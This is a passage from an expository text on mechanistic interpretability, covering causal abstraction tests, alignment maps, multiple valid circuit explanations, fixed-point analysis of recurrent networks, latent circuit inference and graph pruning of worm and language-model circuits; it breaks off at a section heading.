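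Large networks rarely pass the test on every pair of inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on these networks as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the criteria for a match.

Geiger and colleagues faced this problem with BERT, an early language model. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. The algorithm they compared it with works up from small phrases to whole sentences. One step finds the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences. They swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest set in which every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicted. For almost every step, they found a location in BERT where this set was substantial. The sets were much smaller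 in another type of network, which answered 46% of the test questions correctly, compared with 88% for BERT.

Selecting only the examples that passed overstates the fit, and Geiger and colleagues required only that each set include at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer. The contrast between the two networks is therefore better evidence than the size of any one set. They also trained probes, classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. The probes recovered the relation between the objects at almost every location tested, but swapping worked at only a few. Much of the information that probes can decode from BERT evidently does not affect its answers.

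### A perfect score without the addition

If a location passes the test, Geiger and colleagues conclude that it encodes the aligned variable and plays that variable's causal role. In their example, this means the network combines a and b at that location and then adds c.

A network can match an algorithm on every intervention without following the algorithm's steps. Suppose the algorithm computes S = a + b and then adds c, while the network has three hidden units that copy a, b and c, and an output that adds all three at once. Let units 1 and 2 together stand for S, with their sum as its value. Copying both units from a run on a source input (a′, b′, c′) into a run on (a, b, c) gives a′ + b′ + c, the same result as replacing S in the algorithm. This holds for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, although the network never adds a and b before it adds c. The network also scores 100%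 for algorithms that start with b + c or a + c.

A perfect score shows that the rest of the network responds to the aligned activity only through a + b, so any two states of units 1 and 2 with the same sum lead to the same output. This causal fact lets us predict the result of every swap, but it doesn't show whether the network has already done the addition by that point. A smaller swap can settle that here. Copying only unit 1 from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If units 1 and 2 held only the sum, no swap from that source could produce 9.

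The score also depends on which states the researcher tries. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, for cases where the researcher can check only values that the network produces. In the adder, S runs from 0 to 18, so swaps can't show what the network would do if unit 1 held 50.

### Variables spread over several units

Often no unit or group of units holds the variable by itself. Suppose unit 1 holds 2S − c, unit 2 holds S + 2c, and the output is 0.2 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, which again equals S + c. The units hold 3 and 9 for the base (1, 2, 3), and 12 and 21 for the source (4, 5, 6). Copying unit 1 from the source gives an output of 7.8, and copying unit 2 gives 13.2, so neither gives 12.

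The two units together still encode S, as (2 × unit 1 + unit 2) / 5, and c, as (2 × unit 2 − unit 1) / 5. Changing the combination for S from 3 to 9 while keeping the one for c at 3 sets both units to 15, and the output is then 12.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such combinations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains an alignment map, a function that converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

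In the original method, the map is a rotation, so each coordinate is a direction in activation space. This assumes that the network stores its variables along directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The choice of map also matters for other methods. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many of them in the same terms, including circuit analysis and activation steering.

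### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, and some networks do seem to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any one-to-one function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

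- one could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts or digital images;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network does the task correctly.

Roughly, activations that identify the input also determine S and any other variable that can be calculated from the input. A flexible map can calculate such a variable and put it in its own coordinate. After the swap, the map converts the new coordinates back into activations, and it can produce activations that lead to the right output. The swap can therefore succeed because the map carries out the algorithm, even if the network carries out none of it.

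Sutter and colleagues also tried this on Pythia, a family of language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size before any training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task.

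The fit was worse after training than before for the two smallest models, which is a strange result for a test of what a network has learned. The largest model began to answer correctly only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

A second experiment shows that the choice of map can change where a variable appears to be. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take four short lists of numbers and say whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With rotations, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network had finished with those comparisons by then. With a non-linear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even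 in a network with random weights. However, the accuracy for an algorithm that first copies the first list stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the limited size of their non-linear map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

Rotations gave more sensible results with Pythia, where their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues take this as informal support for using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, though they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Restricting the map lowers the risk of finding variables that the network doesn't use, but it may cause the test to miss one that the network does use.

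One could instead penalize complexity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus its complexity, and call it "hard to vary" if no small change to it would improve the score. If the alignment map counts as part of the explanation, an eight-layer map receives a large penalty. Penalizing the map this way seems right, but different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

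### Counting the explanations that pass

Even without such powerful maps, the usual criteria can accept many explanations of one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A".

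Researchers searched in two directions for explanations of a network that computes XOR. In the first, they listed every part of the network that still computes XOR when the rest is removed, then every way to read each part's units as logical operations. In the second, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of units that represent its intermediate steps with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

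In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, the first search found 85 circuits with no errors. They had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. The second search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

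These totals overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may compute the same thing twice. XOR is also an easy test, because its four inputs (apart from some added noise) give only 16 ordered pairs, each with a one-bit answer, whereas the adder has a million pairs and 28 possible answers. Training the same small network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations.

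However, the problem can persist in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to help someone predict or control the network. Either of two algorithms that pass will do for that purpose. It does matter to someone who wants to know the mechanism, because the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation, in terms of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent. They could be right even if the current criteria cannot identify that explanation.

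Having multiple explanations is sometimes harmless, because they may differ only in how detailed they are. For example, every circuit is an interpretation of itself under the definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Méloux and colleagues tried to avoid counting such cases by comparing only explanations with the same aim and way of simplifying.

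Later researchers looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters produced circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable, so those differences are weak evidence about the mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Some variation between circuits may therefore not be harmless.

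In language models from three families, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Perhaps many different small changes can alter an uncertain answer. If so, it would be wise to test a proposed circuit on questions the model answers confidently.

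### Linear maps can create a connection

The 2025 theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English language model that chooses between "is" and "are". One direction in its activations separates sentences about a man from sentences about a woman. Another pushes the next verb towards the singular or the plural. The two directions are normally unrelated.

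A linear map can define a coordinate that combines two directions in a network's activations. Copying the value of this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the activations along both directions, and the verb becomes "are". The model then seems to follow the absurd rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call the combined coordinate a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of sentences are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found such a coordinate using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two dimensions.

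This rule is easy to reject because it fails before any swap: the model ordinarily writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and results from an earlier benchmark suggested that models might carry a one as schoolchildren do. If it does, inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible map found it, and such swaps were highly effective in the best layer.

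Sutter and colleagues then erased the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model relied on this carry signal, it should have started getting sums wrong. This result is not conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a removed part. But the same signal could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no method of carrying requires. This suggests the map supplied the connection between the signal and the answers.

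The three-digit adder shows why such cases can be hard to classify. Suppose that unit 1 holds a + b + c, unit 2 holds a + b − c, and the output is unit 1. Half the sum of the units is a + b, and half their difference is c. The units hold 6 and 0 for the input (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing a + b in the first run with its value from the second, while keeping c, changes the units to 12 and 6, so the output is 12, as predicted. A map that only rotates and flips the axes therefore scores 100%, although the output doesn't depend on unit 2 and unit 1 already contains the total.

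Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that results like this are illusions, because they rely on activity that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that relying on such activity isn't wrong in itself. The arithmetic gives their reply some support, because this network and the one whose units hold 2S − c and S + 2c differ only in the direction and scale of their axes, and a method that allows any rotation has to treat them alike. This network has a separate part for a + b only if directions, and not just units, can count as components.

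### Predictions that the fitting did not use

Testing on new inputs catches some bad alignments. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the map worked on new sentences that used familiar names, but its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. The hypothesis concerned only the order of the names, so a faithful alignment should have worked on the new names too. New inputs are most useful when they differ from the old ones in ways that should not matter if the hypothesis is true.

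Parasite features can pass this kind of test, since the linear maps worked on examples outside their training data. Detecting them requires a different intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends stating what operation a component performs, then working out which later quantities an intervention should and should not change. An effect on the final output may fit several accounts of what the component does.

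For example, when mice prepare to move, activity on both sides of a brain area predicts the coming movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay that precedes the movement. Both experiments were needed to show that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

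Researchers can also state their assumptions in advance. *Position* (2026) lists the assumptions behind common methods and argues that papers should disclose them. When researchers swap activations, for instance, they assume that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the swap doesn't activate a circuit that is normally dormant. They can test the first assumption by disabling the components, which should destroy the behaviour. They can test the second by checking whether the later layers look much as they do in an ordinary run that gives the same answer.

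## What dynamical systems analysis shows about trained networks

Unlike a test for causal abstraction, dynamical systems analysis can start without an algorithm to compare with the network. The researcher finds the places in state space where the network's state slows down or stops, and uses them to work out how the network does its task. Most of this work is on recurrent networks. It often shows clearly how the state moves, but it is less clear when this tells us anything about the network's components.

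### Finding where a network slows down

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard method. They write the trained network as

dx/dt = F(x)

where x lists all the activations and F gives their rates of change. At a fixed point, F(x) = 0. Letting the network run until it settles will find attractors, and running the equations backwards will find points that repel in every direction. Neither procedure finds saddles.

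To find all three kinds, Sussillo and Barak define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else, so a computer can search for fixed points by moving x downhill on q. They repeat the search from many starting states, usually ones that the network passes through while doing its task.

One of their examples has two variables:

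dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

This system has attractors at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and a saddle at (0, 0). Starting from (0.2, 0.1), the system converges to the attractor at (1, 0.5), but moving downhill on q from the same point leads to the saddle.

The next step is to linearise, which means replacing F near a fixed point with its best straight-line approximation. A small displacement δ from the fixed point then obeys

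dδ/dt = Jδ

where the matrix J records how strongly each activation affects each rate of change. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of J, a displacement grows or shrinks without turning, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so displacements grow along one direction and shrink along the other. At both attractors, all the eigenvalues are −1. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, in which case the state spirals and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

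Linearising can also help where the state merely moves slowly. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

If a is slightly negative, there are two fixed points. If a is slightly positive, there are none, but the state still slows down near (0.5, 0.5), where they used to be. It takes about 2π/√a time units to pass through this region, or 63 when a is 0.01, which may be longer than the whole task. Ross's class I neurons fire slowly just above their threshold for the same reason. Sussillo and Barak call such a region the ghost of a fixed point. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) reserves the term for slow points that attract nearby states along every direction except the slow one, so that those states converge onto a single path.

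### A network that remembers three bits

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally pulses to +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse from its matching input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network must be able to store any of eight combinations of signs.

After training the network, they searched from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination. Another 16 are saddles with a single unstable direction, and states that start just to either side of such a saddle move to different attractors. The last two have four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

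To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of the pulse that normally flips the first bit from −1 to +1. As they strengthened the pulse, the state came closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new attractor. This explains why a weak pulse leaves the memory unchanged while a full-sized one flips it.

Each of the 26 fixed points is a setting of all 1,000 activations, so none of them is a component. The full equations include every unit and connection, but the list of fixed points summarises only their joint effect. Someone who wanted to erase the second bit by cutting a connection could not use the list to choose which one.

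Another of their networks has 200 units and produces a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specifies. For each input, the network's state travels around a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The linear approximation at that point has two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of their eigenvalues closely matches the required frequency. The network's oscillation can thus depend on a point that its state never visits in normal operation, which would be hard to discover by looking at individual units.

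### A line that keeps a running count

These tasks are deliberately simple. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on each of three collections of reviews. The networks read a text one word at a time, updating their state h with each word x:

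hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A fixed point here is a state that an update leaves unchanged. The researchers looked for such states with the input set to zero and found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, lying close to a single curve. Words such as "amazing" move the state one way along this curve, words such as "horrible" move it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. The state's position at the end of the review determines the network's answer. This arrangement is a line attractor, like the one in the standard model of how the brain holds the eyes still.

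The eigenvalues show how long the network remembers each push. In a network that updates in steps, each update multiplies a displacement by the eigenvalue λ, so the displacement lasts if the size of λ is close to 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert this into a number of words:

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

A decaying displacement shrinks to about 37% of its original size after τ words. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, τ was about 1,000 for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a displacement caused by the first word still has about 84% of its size at the end if τ is 1,000, but only about 17% if τ is 100. The line attractor therefore explains why the network can give early and late words nearly equal weight.

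The linear approximation predicted the network's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over many words, and a network run entirely on the approximation classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse, so linear models can do this task fairly well. The approximation is good evidence about how one word affects the network's state at one step, but it cannot replace the whole network.

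Keeping a running count also ignores word order, so it doesn't explain how a network might process "not bad". On Yelp reviews, the three types of network with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, scored about two percentage points higher than a classifier that ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that these networks had an additional mechanism for such phrases, and *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined how networks handle context. On IMDB film reviews, however, that classifier scored higher than all four types of network, so there may have been little beyond counting to explain.

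The same idea extends to tasks with more than two answers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier findings that networks sorting texts into N categories have attractors that form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions. The simplex is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Its dimensions correspond to the running totals the network has to keep.

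### The same fixed points in different architectures

A line attractor would be less interesting if only one network design produced it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports on 2,880 networks trained for each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, size, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and random starting point.

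They compared the networks in two ways. First, they measured how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. Some trained networks resembled untrained networks of their own type more than trained networks of another type, although the untrained ones could not do the task.

For the second comparison, they turned the fixed points of each three-bit network into a graph whose nodes are the fixed points and whose edges give the probability that a state starting near one will end up at another. These graphs were much more alike across architectures. The researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10% of the population, so the true similarity is somewhat weaker than the comparison suggests. Some of the similarity is also unsurprising, because any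 network that stores three bits indefinitely needs at least eight separate stable states. The similarity in the saddles is more informative, since the task doesn't so obviously require a particular arrangement of saddles.

Some of these networks have gates and some do not. Their shared fixed points, rather than their components, explain what they have in common, much as Ross's single equation does for different neurons. The fixed points don't explain how the gates of one network, or the plain connections of another, produce them.

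### Motifs that one network uses for several tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, came closer to linking dynamics with parts. They trained each network on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give animals. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, stores it through a delay, and then responds in that direction. In another, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies the task.

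The network holds the direction with a ring attractor, a closed loop of approximate fixed points with one point for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues asked whether two tasks use the same ring or two similar ones. If u₁ and u₂ are the inputs for the two tasks, one can give the network a mixture,

(1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

and find the fixed points as α goes from 0 to 1 in small steps. If the ring moves smoothly from its place in one task to its place in the other, they count it as a single ring that both tasks share. They call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. A sudden jump suggests separate motifs but doesn't prove it, since some other path between the two inputs might have been smooth.

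This analysis works well here because the inputs stay constant within each stage of a task, as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains. The network then has a definite set of fixed points for each stage. Driscoll and colleagues warn that the method may not suit tasks whose inputs change continuously.

To find the units responsible, they also grouped units by the stages of the tasks in which their activity varied most, then disabled one group at a time by setting its output to zero. Disabling one of these groups harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. Without it, the fixed points during the stimulus barely moved. During the response, the ring normally rotates to where the output weights can read it, but without this group it barely rotated.

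The units in this group are reasonable candidates for components, since removing them disrupts a specific activity. The result is still a mechanism sketch because it doesn't show how the units' connections turn the ring. Driscoll and colleagues also acknowledge that they used an arbitrary threshold to divide units into groups, and in two cases they combined neighbouring groups before disabling them.

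Whether a motif belongs to particular units depends on the network's activation function. When activations could not be negative, different motifs tended to use different units. Networks with tanh, which allows negative activations, had similar motifs, but these were spread over directions that did not line up with single units, so disabling a group of units would not isolate a motif.

The motifs also help explain how fast a network learns something new. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, then froze the connections among the units and trained only the input that signals a new task. The new task was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Training on two earlier tasks, one with a memory delay and the other with an opposite response, prepared the networks about as well as training on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the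 opposite direction learned the new task more slowly. Knowing which motifs a network has can therefore help researchers predict what it will learn easily, even if they don't know how its connections produce those motifs.

### From dynamics back to connections

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, object that fixed-point analysis doesn't show how a network's connections produce a particular arrangement of fixed points. They propose fitting a small circuit to the activity of a large network and then looking for that circuit in the large network's weights.

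In their task, the network sees a stimulus with both a colour and a direction of motion. A cue tells it which of the two should determine whether it chooses left or right. The network has 50 units, and the small circuit has eight nodes, two each for the cue, the colour, the motion and the choice. Their model is

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu)

where y is the activity of the 50 units, x is the activity of the eight nodes, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix w gives the connections among the nodes, and v connects them to the task's inputs u. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that stands for one node. The computer adjusts all these numbers until the small circuit makes the right choices and reproduces the network's activity. The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance on test data.

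In this circuit, the nodes for the cue inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant feature. If the cue is for motion, it suppresses colour, so colour doesn't affect the choice. A good fit does not show that the large network works this way, but the model has a further consequence that the researchers could check. If it is right, the large network's weights W should satisfy, at least approximately,

QᵀWQ = w

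This equation reduces 2,500 connections to 64 by adding up how strongly the units in one node's pattern drive the units in another's. Langdon and Engel had fitted the circuit without using W, and its connections had a correlation of 0.89 with those calculated from W.

They then changed the connections. To weaken the influence of node j on node i by an amount d, one subtracts

d qᵢqⱼᵀ

from W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the patterns for the two nodes. If a unit has a value of 0.2 in the first pattern and another has 0.3 in the second, and d is 0.5, the connection from the second unit to the first changes by only 0.03. But many connections change together. Weakening the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes made the large network's choices depend on colour when they should not have, as the small circuit predicted. Weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice made the network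 choose right less often when colour was relevant.

This is stronger evidence than a successful fit or a successful swap in distributed alignment search, because the researchers did not train Q to make these changes work. The changes tested predictions about weights not used in the fit.

Langdon and Engel also trained a linear decoder to read the motion from the network's activity. The decoder worked even when motion was irrelevant, which seemed to contradict the idea that the network suppresses irrelevant features. But the network made little use of this unsuppressed information. Pushing the activity along the decoder's direction hardly affected the choice, whereas an equally strong push along the circuit's motion direction did affect it.

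The method still depends on the choice of nodes. The researchers chose eight to match the task's inputs and outputs, so they might have missed an intermediate step with no counterpart in the task. But eight dimensions accounted for nearly 98% of the variance in the network's activity, which makes a large omission less likely. Each node is also a pattern of activity across many units, so it can be a component only if such patterns count as components.

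Repeated fits to one network gave almost the same circuit, with correlations averaging 0.98 among the best fits. Across 200 networks trained to the same level of performance, however, the circuits fell into three groups, two of which treated the stimuli asymmetrically. The task therefore didn't completely determine the circuit, although every network solved it with some version of suppression.

### Layers as time steps

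Transformers don't fit this approach as easily, because it isn't obvious what should count as time. One option is to treat each layer as a time step. Each layer adds its results to a running set of activations known as the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

This looks like the update of a recurrent network, but each layer usually has its own weights, which is why the function fₗ has a subscript. One layer may leave a state unchanged and the next may change it completely.

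Suppose one layer moves x halfway towards 1 and the next moves it halfway towards −1. Each layer has an attractor on its own. If x starts at 0, the first layer moves it to 0.5 and the second moves it to −0.25. The state never reaches either attractor, and in an ordinary transformer it passes through each layer only once. One could make the rule the same at every step by including the layer number in the state, but that number always increases, so the enlarged state would have no fixed points.

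Plotting how activations move from layer to layer can still be useful. States that start apart may come together, which suggests that the layers in between discard the difference between them. Calling the place where they meet an attractor also implies that the state would stay there if the process continued, but when every layer has different weights, there is no definite way for the process to continue.

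Another option is to treat each new token as a time step. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, but it also keeps activations for all the earlier ones, so its state grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network processing a review has to compress the earlier text into a fixed number of activations, which is why a line attractor is useful. A transformer's attention heads can access an early word's activations directly, so the transformer may not need an attractor to retain information about that word.

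The comparison with recurrent networks has a better basis in looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. Suppose the two layers above form such a block. One pass changes x to

x/4 − 1/4

and repeating the block brings x to a fixed point at −1/3. Each pass reduces the remaining distance to a quarter, so the eigenvalue is 1/4. If the block also adds a number e computed from the prompt on every pass, the fixed point moves to (4e − 1)/3. The same weights can then lead to different answers for different prompts, because each prompt gives the block a different fixed point.

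A looped block can also settle into a cycle. If one pass changes x to −tanh(2x), the only fixed point is 0, and it is unstable. Nearby states end up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. If the sign of x determines the answer, the answer flips depending on whether the block stops after an odd or even number of passes. A researcher who looked only at the final activations would miss the cycle, but could detect it by running the block once more.

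Even in a looped model, a fixed point matters only if the state gets close to it in the number of passes the model uses. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, about 43% of the initial distance remains after eight passes, so the model may read out its answer long before the state settles. It may also compute the answer in the first few passes and use the rest to preserve it. A researcher could run the same prompt with the block starting from a different state. If the answer stays the same, the model doesn't depend on the original starting state, but the researcher would still have to disable attention heads or other parts to find out what determines the fixed point.

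### When a dynamical account is mechanistic

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* allows that a path through state space may be the right description of the mechanism in recurrent computation. It recommends treating this choice of description as a hypothesis and checking it against descriptions at neighbouring levels. That seems sensible, since the two-unit memory and its rival can follow the same path with different connections.

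Langdon and Engel distinguish dynamical accounts from circuit accounts by the predictions they allow. A dynamical account lets researchers predict what will happen if they push the network into another state or change its input. A circuit account also lets them predict how the dynamics will change if they alter a connection. By this standard, the latent circuit is a mechanistic explanation, but the fixed points of the three-bit memory are not yet one. The motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found meet it only partly, because disabling a group of units changes a known part of the dynamics but the role of each connection remains unknown.

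The two kinds of account can be true of the same network. Earlier researchers explained the colour-and-motion task with a "selection vector", a direction that determines which inputs the dynamics near a fixed point will accumulate. Many saw this as an alternative to suppression. Langdon and Engel found the same selection vector in their networks and concluded that it describes what the inhibitory connections do close to a fixed point.

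A dynamical account can explain why a sentiment network remembers the first word of a review, or why a memory resists weak pulses, without identifying the network's components. These explanations support predictions about new inputs and disturbances, so they do more than summarise recordings. But they hold only as long as changes to the connections don't alter the dynamics. When Sussillo and Barak added small random changes to the weights of a network that averages its last two inputs, its stored values began to drift. They could find the damage by repeating their analysis on the altered network, but they could not have worked out from the original slow points which changes to avoid.

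## What graph descriptions show about trained networks

A graph description starts from a network's connections, whereas fixed points rarely show which connections the network depends on. Researchers use graphs to find the parts that produce a behaviour, describe how those parts work together, and calculate statistics about a network's structure. The diagrams can look similar even when their nodes and edges stand for very different things.

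### Pruning a worm's wiring diagram

In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) pruned a graph of the *C. elegans* wiring diagram to find the neurons that might steer the worm. The nodes are neurons, the edges are chemical or electrical connections, and the weight of an edge is the number of contacts anatomists counted between the two cells. This number does not measure the strength of the connection, and for most connections nobody knew whether they excite or inhibit.

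Choosing one type of sensory neuron (ASE) and one type of motor neuron (SMB) hardly narrowed the search, because the routes between them include 88% of the worm's neurons. Limiting the routes to three steps, the fewest that let every sensory neuron reach every motor neuron, left 23 neurons. Dropping connections with a single contact left ten: the sensory and motor neurons, plus the left and right cells of each of two other types, AIY and AIZ.

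Both cuts are based on guesses that signals fade along long routes and that more contacts make a stronger connection. Izquierdo and Beer therefore put the ten neurons into a simulated worm and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the strengths and signs of the connections. Of 100 runs, 17 failed to produce a competent worm and 27 produced very good ones. The worms from these 27 runs steered much as real worms do, by comparing concentrations as the head swings from side to side, although the algorithm had rewarded them only for approaching the source efficiently.

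These ten neurons could steer a worm if their connections had suitable strengths. This doesn't show that they do so in a real worm, since the algorithm could use any strengths that worked. The 27 networks also work differently from one another. Disabling one AIY cell severely impaired most of them but left some able to steer, while disabling one AIZ cell impaired them all. In the best network, the right AIZ cell responds to falls in concentration even though the AIY cell that feeds it does not. The signal reaches it through an electrical connection with the left AIZ cell. This can't be worked out from the wiring diagram alone, because all 27 networks share the same diagram.

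Zednik argues that neuroscientists explain behaviour by combining graphs with simulations and dynamical models, and this study needed all three. In *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) later found that information flowed through the networks in a consistent way even though their connection strengths differed greatly. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes salt steering as following the proposed route, from ASE through cells such as AIY and AIZ to SMB.

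However, researchers can't use a pruned graph to find out whether the parts outside it could have done the job. Experimenters had destroyed both AIY cells in real worms, but Izquierdo and Beer could not usefully repeat this in their model. They had already removed every other route, so the simulated worm was bound to fail.

### Pruning a language model

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a procedure that automatically prunes a language model to find the circuit for a given task. The procedure treats the model as a graph whose nodes are a transformer's attention heads and its MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each piece of text separately). An edge is the direct contribution of one node's output to a later node's input. The procedure either keeps or removes each edge, so the edges of the finished graph have no weights.

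The procedure works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the signal on the edge with the signal from a different, misleading input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the edge permanently. Conmy and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task that requires completing a span of years with an end year later than the start year. The procedure kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

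This is more direct evidence than the worm study could provide, because the network's weights are known and the researchers can cut its actual connections. But Zednik points out that pruning presupposes that someone has already divided the system into parts. That assumption was reasonable for the worm. In a trained network, if one attention head does two unrelated jobs, pruning will keep or drop the whole head without revealing that it should have been two nodes.

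Removing edges one at a time can also miss part of a mechanism when parts duplicate each other. Suppose two heads send the signals a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is max(a, b). Cutting a's edge leaves the output at 1, so the procedure removes it. Cutting b's edge now reduces the output to 0, so the procedure keeps it. In the opposite order, it would have kept a's edge and removed b's. Either graph reproduces the network's output but omits half of the mechanism.

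### A circuit for choosing a name

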